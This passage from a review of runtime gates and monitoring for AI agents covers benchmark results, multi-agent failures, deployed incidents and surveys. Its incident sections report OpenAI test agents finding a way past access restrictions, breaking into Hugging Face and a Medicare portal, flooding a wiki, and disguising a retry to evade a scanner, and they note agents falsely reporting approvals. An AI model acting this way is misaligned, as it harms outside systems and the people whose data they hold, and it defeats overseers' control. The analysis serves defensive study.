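LeanGuard's result on tau2-bench is in between. Overall success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, which chance could easily produce, but that doesn't rule out a real loss. In retail, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0%, while it rose by about 2.5 points in each of the other two domains. Two of the Lean rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and one of them, a limit on how often an agent can modify a retail order, probably explains part of the loss in retail. Reddy and colleagues' gates also failed to help in retail, because the tools there already refuse many forbidden requests.

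Completing slightly fewer tasks may be acceptable, because a company can usually finish a request later but may never recover the money from a wrong refund.

Few of the papers measure delay. Reddy and colleagues' gates only read the database and run a few lines of code, so they are probably fast. JevAct's decision model took 2.7 seconds per request on one GPU handling four requests at once. Revisions also add delay, since the agent has to reread the conversation for each one. Revisions increased the text GPT-4.1 processed by 28% in the telecom tasks and 3% in the airline tasks. A few seconds hardly matter before a refund, but they would add up in a run with hundreds of checks.

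### What agents do after a block

Sankar and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps an agent recover. They compared a version of LeanGuard that reported only that the call had not run with one that named the broken rule and added a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

Explaining denials reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. In 30% of cases after a bare denial, the agent next attempted the action with an identical call, which LeanGuard denied again. This fell to 22% after an explanation. With explanations, agents met the missing requirement and then carried out the action for 48 of 526 denied actions (9.1%), compared with 34 of 620 (5.5%) without.

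Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. Agents completed about 28 more tasks but recovered only 14 more times, so recoveries can account for at most about half of the increase. Explanations seem to help, but the effect is small.

A recovery rate of 9% sounds worse than it is, because an agent should not always recover. The researchers sorted all 1,613 policy denials by what would have fixed them:

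| What the agent needed | Denials |
|---|---|
| A different tool, from its own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Different values in the same call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In the 344 cases where the agent needed nothing, the right response was to stop trying. A gate that helped the agent find another way to carry out a forbidden action would be harmful. Completed tasks are therefore a better measure of recovery than repeated calls that eventually succeed.

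Runs in which the agent recovered from a denial at least once succeeded about three quarters of the time, compared with about 35% for runs with a denial but no recovery. Easier tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely, so this difference does not prove that recovery caused the success. Still, the results suggest that a block is less damaging here than in Sah and colleagues' earlier experiment, where at most 21% of runs with a rejection succeeded.

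The agent can also get stuck. On one airline task in Reddy and colleagues' experiment, the gates blocked GPT-4o mini's forbidden change each time, but this didn't give the model a plan that complied with the policy, and it failed all five runs. A company could pass such tasks to a person after a set number of refusals.

Software could sometimes correct a denied call. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that looks for a similar call it can prove the rules allow. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong values, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. Another 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate, which a customer might not want. They ran the search only on recorded denials, so nobody knows yet whether it would help a live agent.

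Feedback also makes it harder to tell why gates raise success. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the reasons their gates gave with every rejection. Comparing these gates with ones that reject actions without giving a reason would separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the rejection.

### New tasks and determined attackers

The people who wrote the rules in these experiments knew the benchmarks. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the airline's policy but chose the final set using the same 50 tasks on which they tested it. Repeating the test with new runs of those tasks showed that the gain was not luck, but not that it would carry over to other tasks. JevAct's telecom checklist was revised after a review of results.

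ActGov directly tests what happens when the work changes. Zhang and colleagues split each benchmark's attacks in half, developed rules on one half and tested them on the other. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent and no attack present, rules developed on AgentDyn allowed it to complete 60% of AgentDyn's tasks, while rules developed on AgentDojo allowed only 10%. On AgentDojo's tasks, the share fell from 75.5% with AgentDojo's own rules to 22.4% with AgentDyn's. No attack succeeded in either transfer test, because rules that do not fit the work block most of it.

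This is a serious problem for companies that often add tools or change procedures, since they would have to revise the rules each time. Generating the rules automatically may not solve it. In a shorter process with no human review and less training data, the best automatically generated rules allowed 53% of AgentDyn's tasks, and rules from two other models allowed about 30%. Because the processes also differed in training data and number of revisions, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the missing human review.

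The range of tasks and models is also narrow. Three of the experiments with live agents use tau2-bench, all with its airline tasks included. GPT-4o mini is old, and LeanGuard's largest agent has only 27 billion parameters. *Think Before You Act* includes one much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The share of telecom tasks it completed in all three runs rose from 74.6% to 82.5%, so stronger models may still benefit from checks, but this result has the same weakness as the other telecom gains.

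None of these experiments includes an attacker who studied the gate being tested and tried to defeat it. The injection tests use attacks from existing benchmarks. Someone who knew how ActGov works would probably target the model that labels facts, since the fixed rules accept its labels. If hidden text caused that model to label a stranger's address as the user's own choice, the rules could approve a payment to it. An attacker facing LeanGuard might instead try to create a false record of consent, or to do the damage in the agent's reply. Low attack success rates on benchmarks are therefore better evidence of protection against known attacks than against people who can keep trying new ones.

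## Studies of several agents working together

The enforcement experiments checked the actions of one agent at a time. Companies also let agents pass work to each other, and a group can break a rule even when each agent's own actions comply. Simulations and annotated logs show that private data can leak, errors can spread and spending limits can fail as agents interact, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in companies.

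### An information barrier with two agents

Banks separate the staff who advise on secret deals from the staff who trade shares, because someone with both kinds of information could misuse it. The separation is known as an information barrier. Kaptein and colleagues describe how two agents could cross it without either breaking a rule of its own. With invented details, the case goes like this:

1. The advisory agent reads a confidential file about a client's plan to buy a company called Norwell.
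2. It asks the trading agent to summarise the bank's recent trades in Norwell shares.
3. The trading agent queries the trading database.
4. It sends back the summary, so the advisory agent now has the deal and the trades in its context.

If each agent has its own gate, neither gate has enough information to object:

| Step | Advisory agent's gate | Trading agent's gate | What a shared record adds |
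|---|---|---|---|
| Read the deal file | permitted for this agent | no information | the advisory agent holds deal data |
| Ask about Norwell | a request to a colleague | a request from a colleague | the request comes from an agent with deal data |
| Query the trades | no information | permitted for this agent | the trading agent holds trading data |
| Return the summary | an answer to its own request | an answer to a colleague | trading data is going to an agent with deal data |

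With the shared record, a gate can apply Kaptein and colleagues' rule, which says that once an agent has read data from one side of the barrier, any action involving the other side is blocked. This stops the request at step 2. Blocking only the answer at step 4 would keep the advisory agent from seeing the trades, but the question would already have revealed to the trading side that the advisers are interested in Norwell.

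For this simple version of the rule, a gate could block the request using only the advisory agent's own history, which contains the deal file, and a fixed list of the agents on the trading side. Kaptein and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that a gate cannot evaluate the rule from one agent's path alone. A shared record becomes necessary when an agent's side depends on what it has read. For example, the bank might also have a research agent that works for everyone. The advisory agent may use its answers if the research agent has read only newspapers, but not if it has just summarised the trading records. The advisory agent's history does not show which of these the research agent has read.

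It is also unclear how much of the helper's history should count against the agent that asked for help. Kaptein and colleagues propose passing back at least the highest sensitivity and the barrier labels, but call the wider question unsolved. The gate misses violations if too little is passed back, but passing back everything means that a research agent that has read from both sides of a barrier makes every agent it answers look suspect, even when the answer is a share price from a newspaper.

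### Separate checks compared with shared ones

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested a similar problem in 119 simulated scenarios. Each agent held a table of harmless data, such as customer names, purchases or insurance claims. A questioner who combined the agents' answers could work out, for example, that a customer called John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was monitoring himself for one. The agents had to refuse questions that led to such conclusions and answer questions that led to harmless ones.

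In each cell of the table, the first number is the share of sensitive conclusions the agents prevented, and the second is the share of harmless conclusions the questioner reached.

| Basis for the decision | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own data | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| Also a list of dangerous combinations and the agent's own past questions | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
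| The same, with several votes by one agent | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| Votes by several agents that share their histories | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

The 31% for Qwen overstates its protection. The questioner reached 69% of the sensitive conclusions and 69% of the harmless ones, so the agents did not distinguish between them. The same is true of Gemini in the first row.

Sharing histories did not clearly improve blocking. With Qwen and Gemini, it prevented fewer sensitive conclusions than repeated votes by a single agent, and with GPT-5 it prevented more. Its main benefit was that Qwen and Gemini refused harmless work less often. This makes sense because an agent with a list of dangerous combinations can refuse to supply its own part whether or not the questioner has the other parts. A shared record lets it answer when the other parts are still missing. The experiment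 is only a rough guide to gates written in code, since language models made every decision and sharing histories also changed which agents voted.

A gate that checks only what leaves the system can miss private data passed between agents. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested teams of agents on 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business, and collected 4,979 valid runs, including single-agent runs for comparison. In 68.8% of the team runs, messages between agents contained private data that the task did not require. The final output contained such data in 27.2% of the team runs. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation with no unnecessary private data, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

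El Yagoubi and colleagues state that checks on final outputs miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs. It is the difference between the 68.9% of runs with a leak anywhere and the 27.2% with a leak in the final output. Output checks therefore miss about 61% of the runs with a leak. Most of these leaks stayed inside the system, and having agents work in teams lowered the share of final outputs that leaked from 43.2% to 27.2%. But once the medical record is in the verification agent's context, that agent can send it on, and its gate can detect this only if the record is labeled.

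### How researchers classify team failures

The most widely used classification of multi-agent failures, MAST, comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It has 14 types of failure, and the researchers applied it to 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks for agent teams. Human experts first labelled 15 runs and agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model labelled the full set, and its kappa with the experts was 0.77.

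Of the labelled failures, 44.2% concerned the design of the system, including how it specified tasks and roles. Another 32.3% concerned coordination between agents, and 23.5% concerned checking the result. Termination problems fall into two of these groups and made up 18.6% of the labelled failures. Agents stopped too early in 6.2% and did not recognise when to stop in 12.4%. Only about a third of the failures were mainly about coordination, and a badly specified task can also cause a single agent to fail.

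These shares come from benchmark tasks and older models, so they may not carry over to companies. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared MAST with failures documented on GitHub and found that 63% of them were of types missing from MAST. For 50 of these cases, the original method put the share at 66% and a closer inspection put it at 78%, and the two methods agreed on only 36 cases. The exact share is uncertain, but MAST probably leaves out most of what goes wrong when developers build and maintain these systems. MAST does make finer distinctions about coordination.

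The share of coordination failures also depends on how much the agents communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to agents that could consult a stronger model. On coding tasks, agents often ignored the advice if they did not decide for themselves when to ask for it. Failures between agents were less prominent on customer-service tasks.

*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that 75.17% of failures in its tests of agent teams were silent. The causes of these failures were also hard to label. Several language models checked the same final answers against the correct ones and gave different detailed causes.

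Newer work covers agents with conflicting interests. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, using models that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent represented a different person or organisation and had its own files, tools and passwords. The researchers identified 20 types of failure. Software tagged the runs, and people verified the most consequential tags. The researchers claim only to show which failures occur, not how often they occur.

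In some of these failures, agents stopped too early. Lead agents often submitted their work before other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. In one legal task, the lead agent said that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent, which it had never contacted, had the document.

### Errors that spread through a team

In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, no agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although a second agent could in principle catch the first one's mistakes. An agent with web access wrongly reported that it had none, and the others accepted this and did not try again. A lead agent relied on another agent's quotations from websites and filed its report with the words "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites itself.

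*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a pipeline, where each agent passes its work to the next. The later agents did not check whether the earlier evidence had any substance, and the pipeline still gave a confident probability as its answer.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best controlled evidence. Agents debated questions in medicine, finance, coding and other fields over one or more rounds. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that lasted more than one round. Three people labelled each of 200 failed debates. Their labels overlapped by 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones, where 1 means identical sets of labels.

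Failures to correct an error appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, partly because any debate that ends with a wrong answer has left an error uncorrected. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but uncorrected errors appeared in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones. Coordination failures appeared in 53% of failed debates and 14% of successful ones. Agreement on wrong answers often began in the second round, when agents first read each other's responses.

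Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of the team at a time, using the same questions. Letting agents look up evidence lowered the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference, although larger teams suppressed correct minority answers more often. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect.

These were debates between open-weight models, with no money at stake. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a reviewer agent as a gate, because a reviewer that reads only the first agent's output may well repeat that agent's mistakes.

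### Limits that disappear in delegation

An agent's permission to act often comes with conditions, such as price ceilings, caps on contract renewals and requirements for approval. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents frequently dropped, narrowed or widened these conditions when they delegated work to other agents. Some agents also acted on expired approvals. In a negotiation, one agent reported "Approved and filed", but the lead agent found no approval on record.

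Suppose a manager lets a purchasing agent spend up to 2,000 on laptops. The agent asks an ordering agent to "order the laptops we discussed" but doesn't mention the limit. The ordering agent has its own limit of 10,000, so its gate allows an order of 3,500. The purchasing agent's gate has no payment to check, because the purchasing agent only sent a message. Wang, Pei and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which a compromised agent gets other agents to do what it isn't authorized to do itself.

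A company can prevent this by having the gates pass on the limit, so the limit doesn't depend on what the agents write. The purchasing agent's gate attaches the manager's limit to the request, and the ordering agent's gate applies the stricter of the two limits, here 2,000. The gates can pass on conditions such as "only after approval" and "valid until Friday" in the same way.

Warnings between agents also need enforcement. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' software tasks, a security agent sent a "BLOCK" message about a malicious package, but the release agent shipped the code anyway. The release agent could ignore the message because it was only text. To enforce it, the release tool would have to refuse any package with an open objection.

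If the purchasing agent passes its limit of 2,000 to two helpers, each could comply and they could still spend 4,000 in total. The gates then need to check the helpers' combined spending against the limit.

### Two payments under one cap

Simultaneous requests can exceed a cap shared by several agents, just as they can exceed the daily transfer cap. If two agents with a joint cap of 10,000 each propose to spend 6,000 at the same time, both gates read a spent total of zero and approve the requests, so 12,000 leaves the account.

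The remedy is to reserve the amount before approving the payment. The gates share one ledger, which handles requests one at a time:

1. The first gate asks for 6,000. Nothing is spent or reserved, so the ledger reserves the amount and the payment can go ahead.
2. The second gate asks for 6,000. The total would be 12,000, so the ledger refuses and the gate blocks the payment.
3. If the first payment succeeds, the ledger records the 6,000 as spent. If it definitely fails, the ledger releases the amount, and the second agent can try again.

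Every payment has to wait for the central ledger, even when no other agent is making a payment. If each request took 5 milliseconds, the ledger could handle at most 200 a second for the whole company. If it went down, the gates would have to fail closed or risk exceeding the cap. Kaptein and colleagues consider the problem manageable because the shared record contains only labels and counters. They expect that only the most sensitive barrier rules may need such strict coordination, but exact spending caps need it too.

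Reservations also cause false blocks. If the first payment waits two hours for a manager who then rejects it, the ledger has blocked the second payment unnecessarily. The company could let reservations expire sooner, but if one expires before a slow payment goes through, the total can exceed the cap again.

A company doesn't need the ledger if it gives each agent its own allowance of 5,000. The total then stays within 10,000 without the agents coordinating, but neither agent can make a payment of 6,000, even on a day when the other spends nothing.

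### Agents that belong to another company

A shared record works only for agents whose actions are recorded in it. A customer may have no point at which to check the actions of a supplier's agent, and the supplier has good reasons not to share the agent's history. Kaptein and colleagues limit their model to a single organisation and leave trust, liability and information sharing between organisations to later research.

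A company can still check what its own agent sends. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, the agents of a vendor and a client settled a dispute over poor service for $24,000. Both agents filed the same settlement, which passed all ten outcome checks. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the incident, and it scored 4 out of 10 for its conduct. A gate on the vendor's outgoing messages could have blocked the disclosure without access to the client's agent, provided the gate recognised the information as confidential.

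Claims from another company's agent are harder to check, because the evidence may be in files that only that company can open. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that verification happened only where the procedure required it, for example where software compared two results and rejected a mismatch. In their sealed-bid auctions, the rule that the highest authorised bid wins kept deceptive buyers from winning. The researchers set the rules for everyone in these simulations, but two real companies would have to agree on the procedure, and on who runs it, before their agents deal with each other.

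## Records from deployed systems: failures, delays and incidents

Simulations can show that a failure is possible, but how long it goes unnoticed in practice depends on who is watching. Detailed public records of agents in use are rare. One covers eight weeks of a personal assistant, and several others concern OpenAI's own agents, which entered or wrote to outside systems during tests. Failures in these records went unnoticed for hours to months, which supports the case against relying on monitoring. The records give less support to runtime gates, because many of the failures involved no forbidden action, and in at least one case the agent got past an existing restriction.

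### Eight weeks of one assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that its owner has run continuously since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs gather and process material using models from eight providers, and the assistant sends the results to its owner as messages and digests. By the end of the study, 4,286 tests covered the code, and 827 automated checks confirmed that the system still met stated conditions.

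Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automated indicator reported normal operation. Wu sorted them into five classes by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live machine behaves differently from the development machine | 1 | Unusual characters crashed a monitoring script, which stayed down for 7 days |
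| The code rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| The error message disappears or loses its cause | 5 | An alert said only "Bad Gateway" when a provider's free quota had run out |
| The system turns an error into believable text | 4 | A model wrote a news analysis based on error messages |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool fails | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

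The invented news analysis began with a malformed character in web text, which caused a request to a model to fail. A logging mistake then put the error message where the next step expected summaries of the owner's notes. A model meant to find themes in those summaries wrote a confident report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis", although the errors came from Wu's own system and not from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The assistant delivered the report as a routine digest, and no test failed.

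Wu considers this class specific to systems built on language models, but one of its four incidents could have happened without one. When a weekly review failed, ordinary backup code sent leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded that a model had written it.

In the longest silent failure, backups to an external drive kept failing for 60 days because macOS does not give scheduled programs full disk access by default. Wu spent several weeks testing six other explanations and ruled each one out. The search took so long partly because the same restriction made the diagnostic tools return empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Wu found the cause only after reading the macOS log, which listed the refused access requests.

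People reading the assistant's messages discovered about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. Wu acknowledges that this share may reflect an unusually attentive owner. A company whose agent writes to thousands of customers has no single reader to notice these failures, so it would have to sample the messages or wait for complaints. Wu also had a language model review the previous day's messages. The review found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in the reviewer itself.

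### Fixed rules and new kinds of failure

Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents to see whether the existing automated checks could have caught them. The checks would have fully caught none of them and given a partial warning for 2. In 12 cases, no check covered that kind of problem. Wu added new checks after each incident, and judged that they would at least half block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases.

The prevention rate near 0% was almost guaranteed, because an incident entered the record only if the automated indicators had missed it. Failures that the checks did prevent are therefore absent. The 87% is a judgement by the system's operators, not a rate measured from actual recurrences. There is some direct evidence that automated checks help. One bug that Wu had fixed in a single place reappeared in eight others two days later. None of the failures for which Wu had created an automatic scan of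 all the code had recurred by the end of the study, but some of those scans had existed for only a few weeks.

The 12 uncovered cases are a problem for gates as well as monitors, since both apply rules written in advance. Even a gate that allowed only actions permitted by a rule would not have stopped the invented news analysis, because reading notes, calling a model and sending a digest were all permitted. To stop it, a gate would have had to check whether the text was true.

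A gate could have stopped another of Wu's incidents. After finishing a task, the agent wrote "task complete" in a file it used for notes. The software running the agent reserved that file for control settings. If the file contained any text, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed code when nothing needed attention. Another component removed that code from outgoing messages, so every message to the agent received an empty reply for 13 hours.

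Wu's remedy was to intercept any write by the model to a reserved file before it takes effect. This is runtime enforcement with a very simple rule, since the gate needs only the file's name. But Wu wrote the rule after the incident. A more obvious rule, such as limiting the agent to its own workspace, would not have helped, because the control file was in the workspace.

Checks can also fail silently. For months, 67 of Wu's checks ran no code and reported success, because their instructions were in a field the program did not read. In another incident, a mistake in eight scripts crashed a new validation step, and the scripts skipped it because Wu had designed them to continue after an error. A gate that fails open could stop working in the same way. Wu now tests each new check by causing the violation it should detect. A company could similarly test a gate by proposing forbidden actions in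 a test environment.

Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, Anthropic's model, which also helped build the system and drafted the paper. No independent person repeated the classification. Most of the incidents were faults in the software around the models, such as scheduling and error handling, so the record is stronger evidence of silent failures in agent systems than of harmful actions by agents.

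### Success codes and lost conversations

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five faults in a different part of the system, the services that route an application's requests to several model providers. These services are also called gateways, but they do not check an agent's actions. Three of the faults caused visible errors. In the other two, the service reported success but damaged the content.

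Pandey and Singh found one of these silent faults in their own stress tests. Their test software kept conversations in a shared store, where simultaneous requests overwrote each other's changes. With five simultaneous conversations, almost all context survived a switch to the backup provider. With 100, about 28% survived, and the backup model received fragments of other conversations. Every request still returned a success code, and the researchers noticed the fault only because they were measuring whether replies stayed consistent with the earlier conversation. The test shows that conversations can disappear silently, but it used a simulated provider and doesn't measure how often this happens in live services.

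A public bug report describes the other silent fault, which occurred in LiteLLM, an open-source service of this kind. When a model made several tool calls at once, LiteLLM gave them all the same number, so the application joined their inputs into one unreadable text. The error appeared only on the next turn and looked like a network problem. LiteLLM's developers have since fixed the fault.

Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures in these services are silent, but five selected cases cannot establish this. Still, lost context matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. If the scheduling agent loses the patient's request to keep the old appointment for now, it may cancel too early. A gate could still block the cancellation, provided it looks up the new appointment in the booking system rather than relying on the conversation.

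### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model designed to work alone for long periods. In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results on GitHub.

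OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, so it was too late to keep the results private. The agent had been instructed to use only Slack, and a technical barrier was in place, but the barrier had a gap, as a gate also can. The hour of attempts did give a usable warning, and a monitor that suspended the agent after repeated attempts to reach outside systems might have prevented the post.

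In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI determined only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its agents were probably responsible. It then informed Hugging Face and began to contain the agents.

These agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, including an automatic review system. The incident is therefore evidence of what agents may do without those safeguards, and does not show that the safeguards fail. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also found the agents behaved worst when they had a possibly impossible task and a lot of time to solve it. A rule that allowed test agents to contact only a fixed list of systems would have forbidden the attack, but whether it would have stopped it depends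 on how well OpenAI had closed off other routes.

Both incidents happened in an AI developer's tests, where agents had much more freedom than a typical refund agent with a few fixed tools. The incidents are better evidence about the risks of agents that can run their own code than about the risks of refund agents.

### Monitoring whole action sequences

The same long-running model also tried to obtain other people's private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. After a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised its second, and wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing so to avoid the scanner. OpenAI argues from such cases that safety controls have to consider what a sequence of actions is likely to lead to, as well as whether each action is allowed.

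A gate that kept a record of earlier blocks could have responded to this case with a simple rule, such as suspending any run after the scanner blocks an attempt to use a credential. The rule would not have to detect the disguise. But it would also stop agents that triggered the scanner by accident, so someone would have to review the suspended runs.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs. It also gave users a better view of the model's actions and added a monitor that checks the whole action sequence for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. After these changes, OpenAI restored limited internal access.

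Like a gate, this monitor can stop a run, but OpenAI does not say whether the monitor holds each action until it has decided. An action may therefore take effect before the monitor raises an alarm about it.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. It says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were probably common enough to matter.

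The severity ratings are also somewhat doubtful. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because the command timed out. A company processing customer orders on the same machine would be unlikely to consider that miss minor.

On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access. The same day, it traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. Both statements can be true because the agents in that attack ran without the deployed safeguards. However, a company that monitors only some of its agents can learn little about the others.

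### Twelve weeks in the Medicare case

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the delay before this was discovered is unusually well documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute. It then turned to the portal, which Services Australia runs, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

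| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Security staff there find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been informed | 92 |

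Neither OpenAI's nor the Australian government's monitoring detected the breach during the first 54 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI found it while reviewing earlier training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might have found it even later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why it had not noticed the access.

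OpenAI already had the incident on file for the next 29 days. It then wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, where the email sat for almost 36 hours. Faster alarms would not have shortened this part of the delay. A company needs someone responsible for notifying those affected, and a contact who will read the message.

Late notice is also common when no AI agent is involved. An audit covered by iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* examined 165 data breaches that Services Australia had reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 of them (71%), the agency took 50 days or more to report the breach after becoming aware of it, longer than OpenAI's 29 days.

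The clearest signal in June was the first denial of access. "Stop when a site denies access" is a sensible instruction but hard to enforce, because the gate would have to detect that a request to a different site was another attempt to get similar data. A list of approved sites is easier to enforce, but the portal publishes statistics on medical spending, so a company might well have approved it for this task. The gate would then have had to distinguish an intrusive request from an ordinary query to the same site.

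OpenAI has since begun monitoring its models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in unintended ways. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that this had allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, even if the 48 hours ran from discovery and not from the access itself. The agent still got in, so this one case, by the company's own account, suggests that better monitoring can greatly shorten a delay without preventing the action.

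### Missing incidents and uneventful runs

Companies usually decide which of their incidents become public. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes one that OpenAI did not disclose. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from its edit history and published a report in September. OpenAI then acknowledged the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

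The signal was very strong, and the wiki's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June. A second article in Fortune (2026) reports that the posts stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses connected with OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down, but the date of discovery is not public. A rule against writing to outside websites would have covered these posts and been much easier to check than a rule about the purpose of a web search.

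Outside reviews can have gaps too. OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine the Hugging Face attack. But Fortune reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the review to roughly the week around the breach. OpenAI is now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so the number of known incidents may rise even if agents behave no worse than before.

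None of these records gives a failure rate. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs, so even 1,000 breaches would be fewer than one in a million. But OpenAI could count only the breaches it recognised, and a company could not apply that figure to its own agents, which do different work under different controls. Wu does not report the number of successful runs. If each of the 40 jobs ran once a day, the eight weeks would include about 2,200 runs, but dividing the incidents by that number would not give a failure rate, because some incidents affected many runs and others affected none, such as the job that never started.

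Judgements about what a gate would have done are also guesses, and hindsight makes them too favourable. For example, the rule against writing to the control file seems obvious after 13 hours of empty replies. In Wu's review, checks written after the incidents did much better than those written before, which suggests how large this bias can be. A company could estimate its own gate's performance more fairly by saving a dated copy of its policies and testing that copy against later incidents.

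## Surveys and official guidance: what companies do and what authorities ask

Public records of agent failures are a poor guide to ordinary companies. Surveys cover many more organisations, and the most detailed one suggests that most agents in use in 2025 took only a few steps before waiting for a user, which weakens the general case against older monitoring. Official guidance sets out what companies ought to do, but neither it nor the surveys measure whether runtime enforcement works.

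### What executives report

For *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Half worked in IT and half in other parts of the business. All their organisations already had at least one AI system in daily use.

Of these leaders, 21% said their organisation had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte does not publish the question or define "mature", so one respondent may have meant a check that every payment must pass and another a monthly committee meeting.

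Deloitte concludes that agents are scaling faster than the guardrails, but its figures for 2025 don't show this. Only 23% of respondents said their organisation used agents at least moderately, about the same as the share claiming mature governance. Deloitte does not report how far the two groups overlap, so anywhere from none to nearly all of the organisations using agents at least moderately could have had mature governance. The supposed gap depends mainly on a forecast that 74% of organisations will use agents at least moderately within two years.

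Executives' forecasts about AI can be far off. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% reported that it had (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Forecasts of agent use may be more accurate, since companies control what they deploy.

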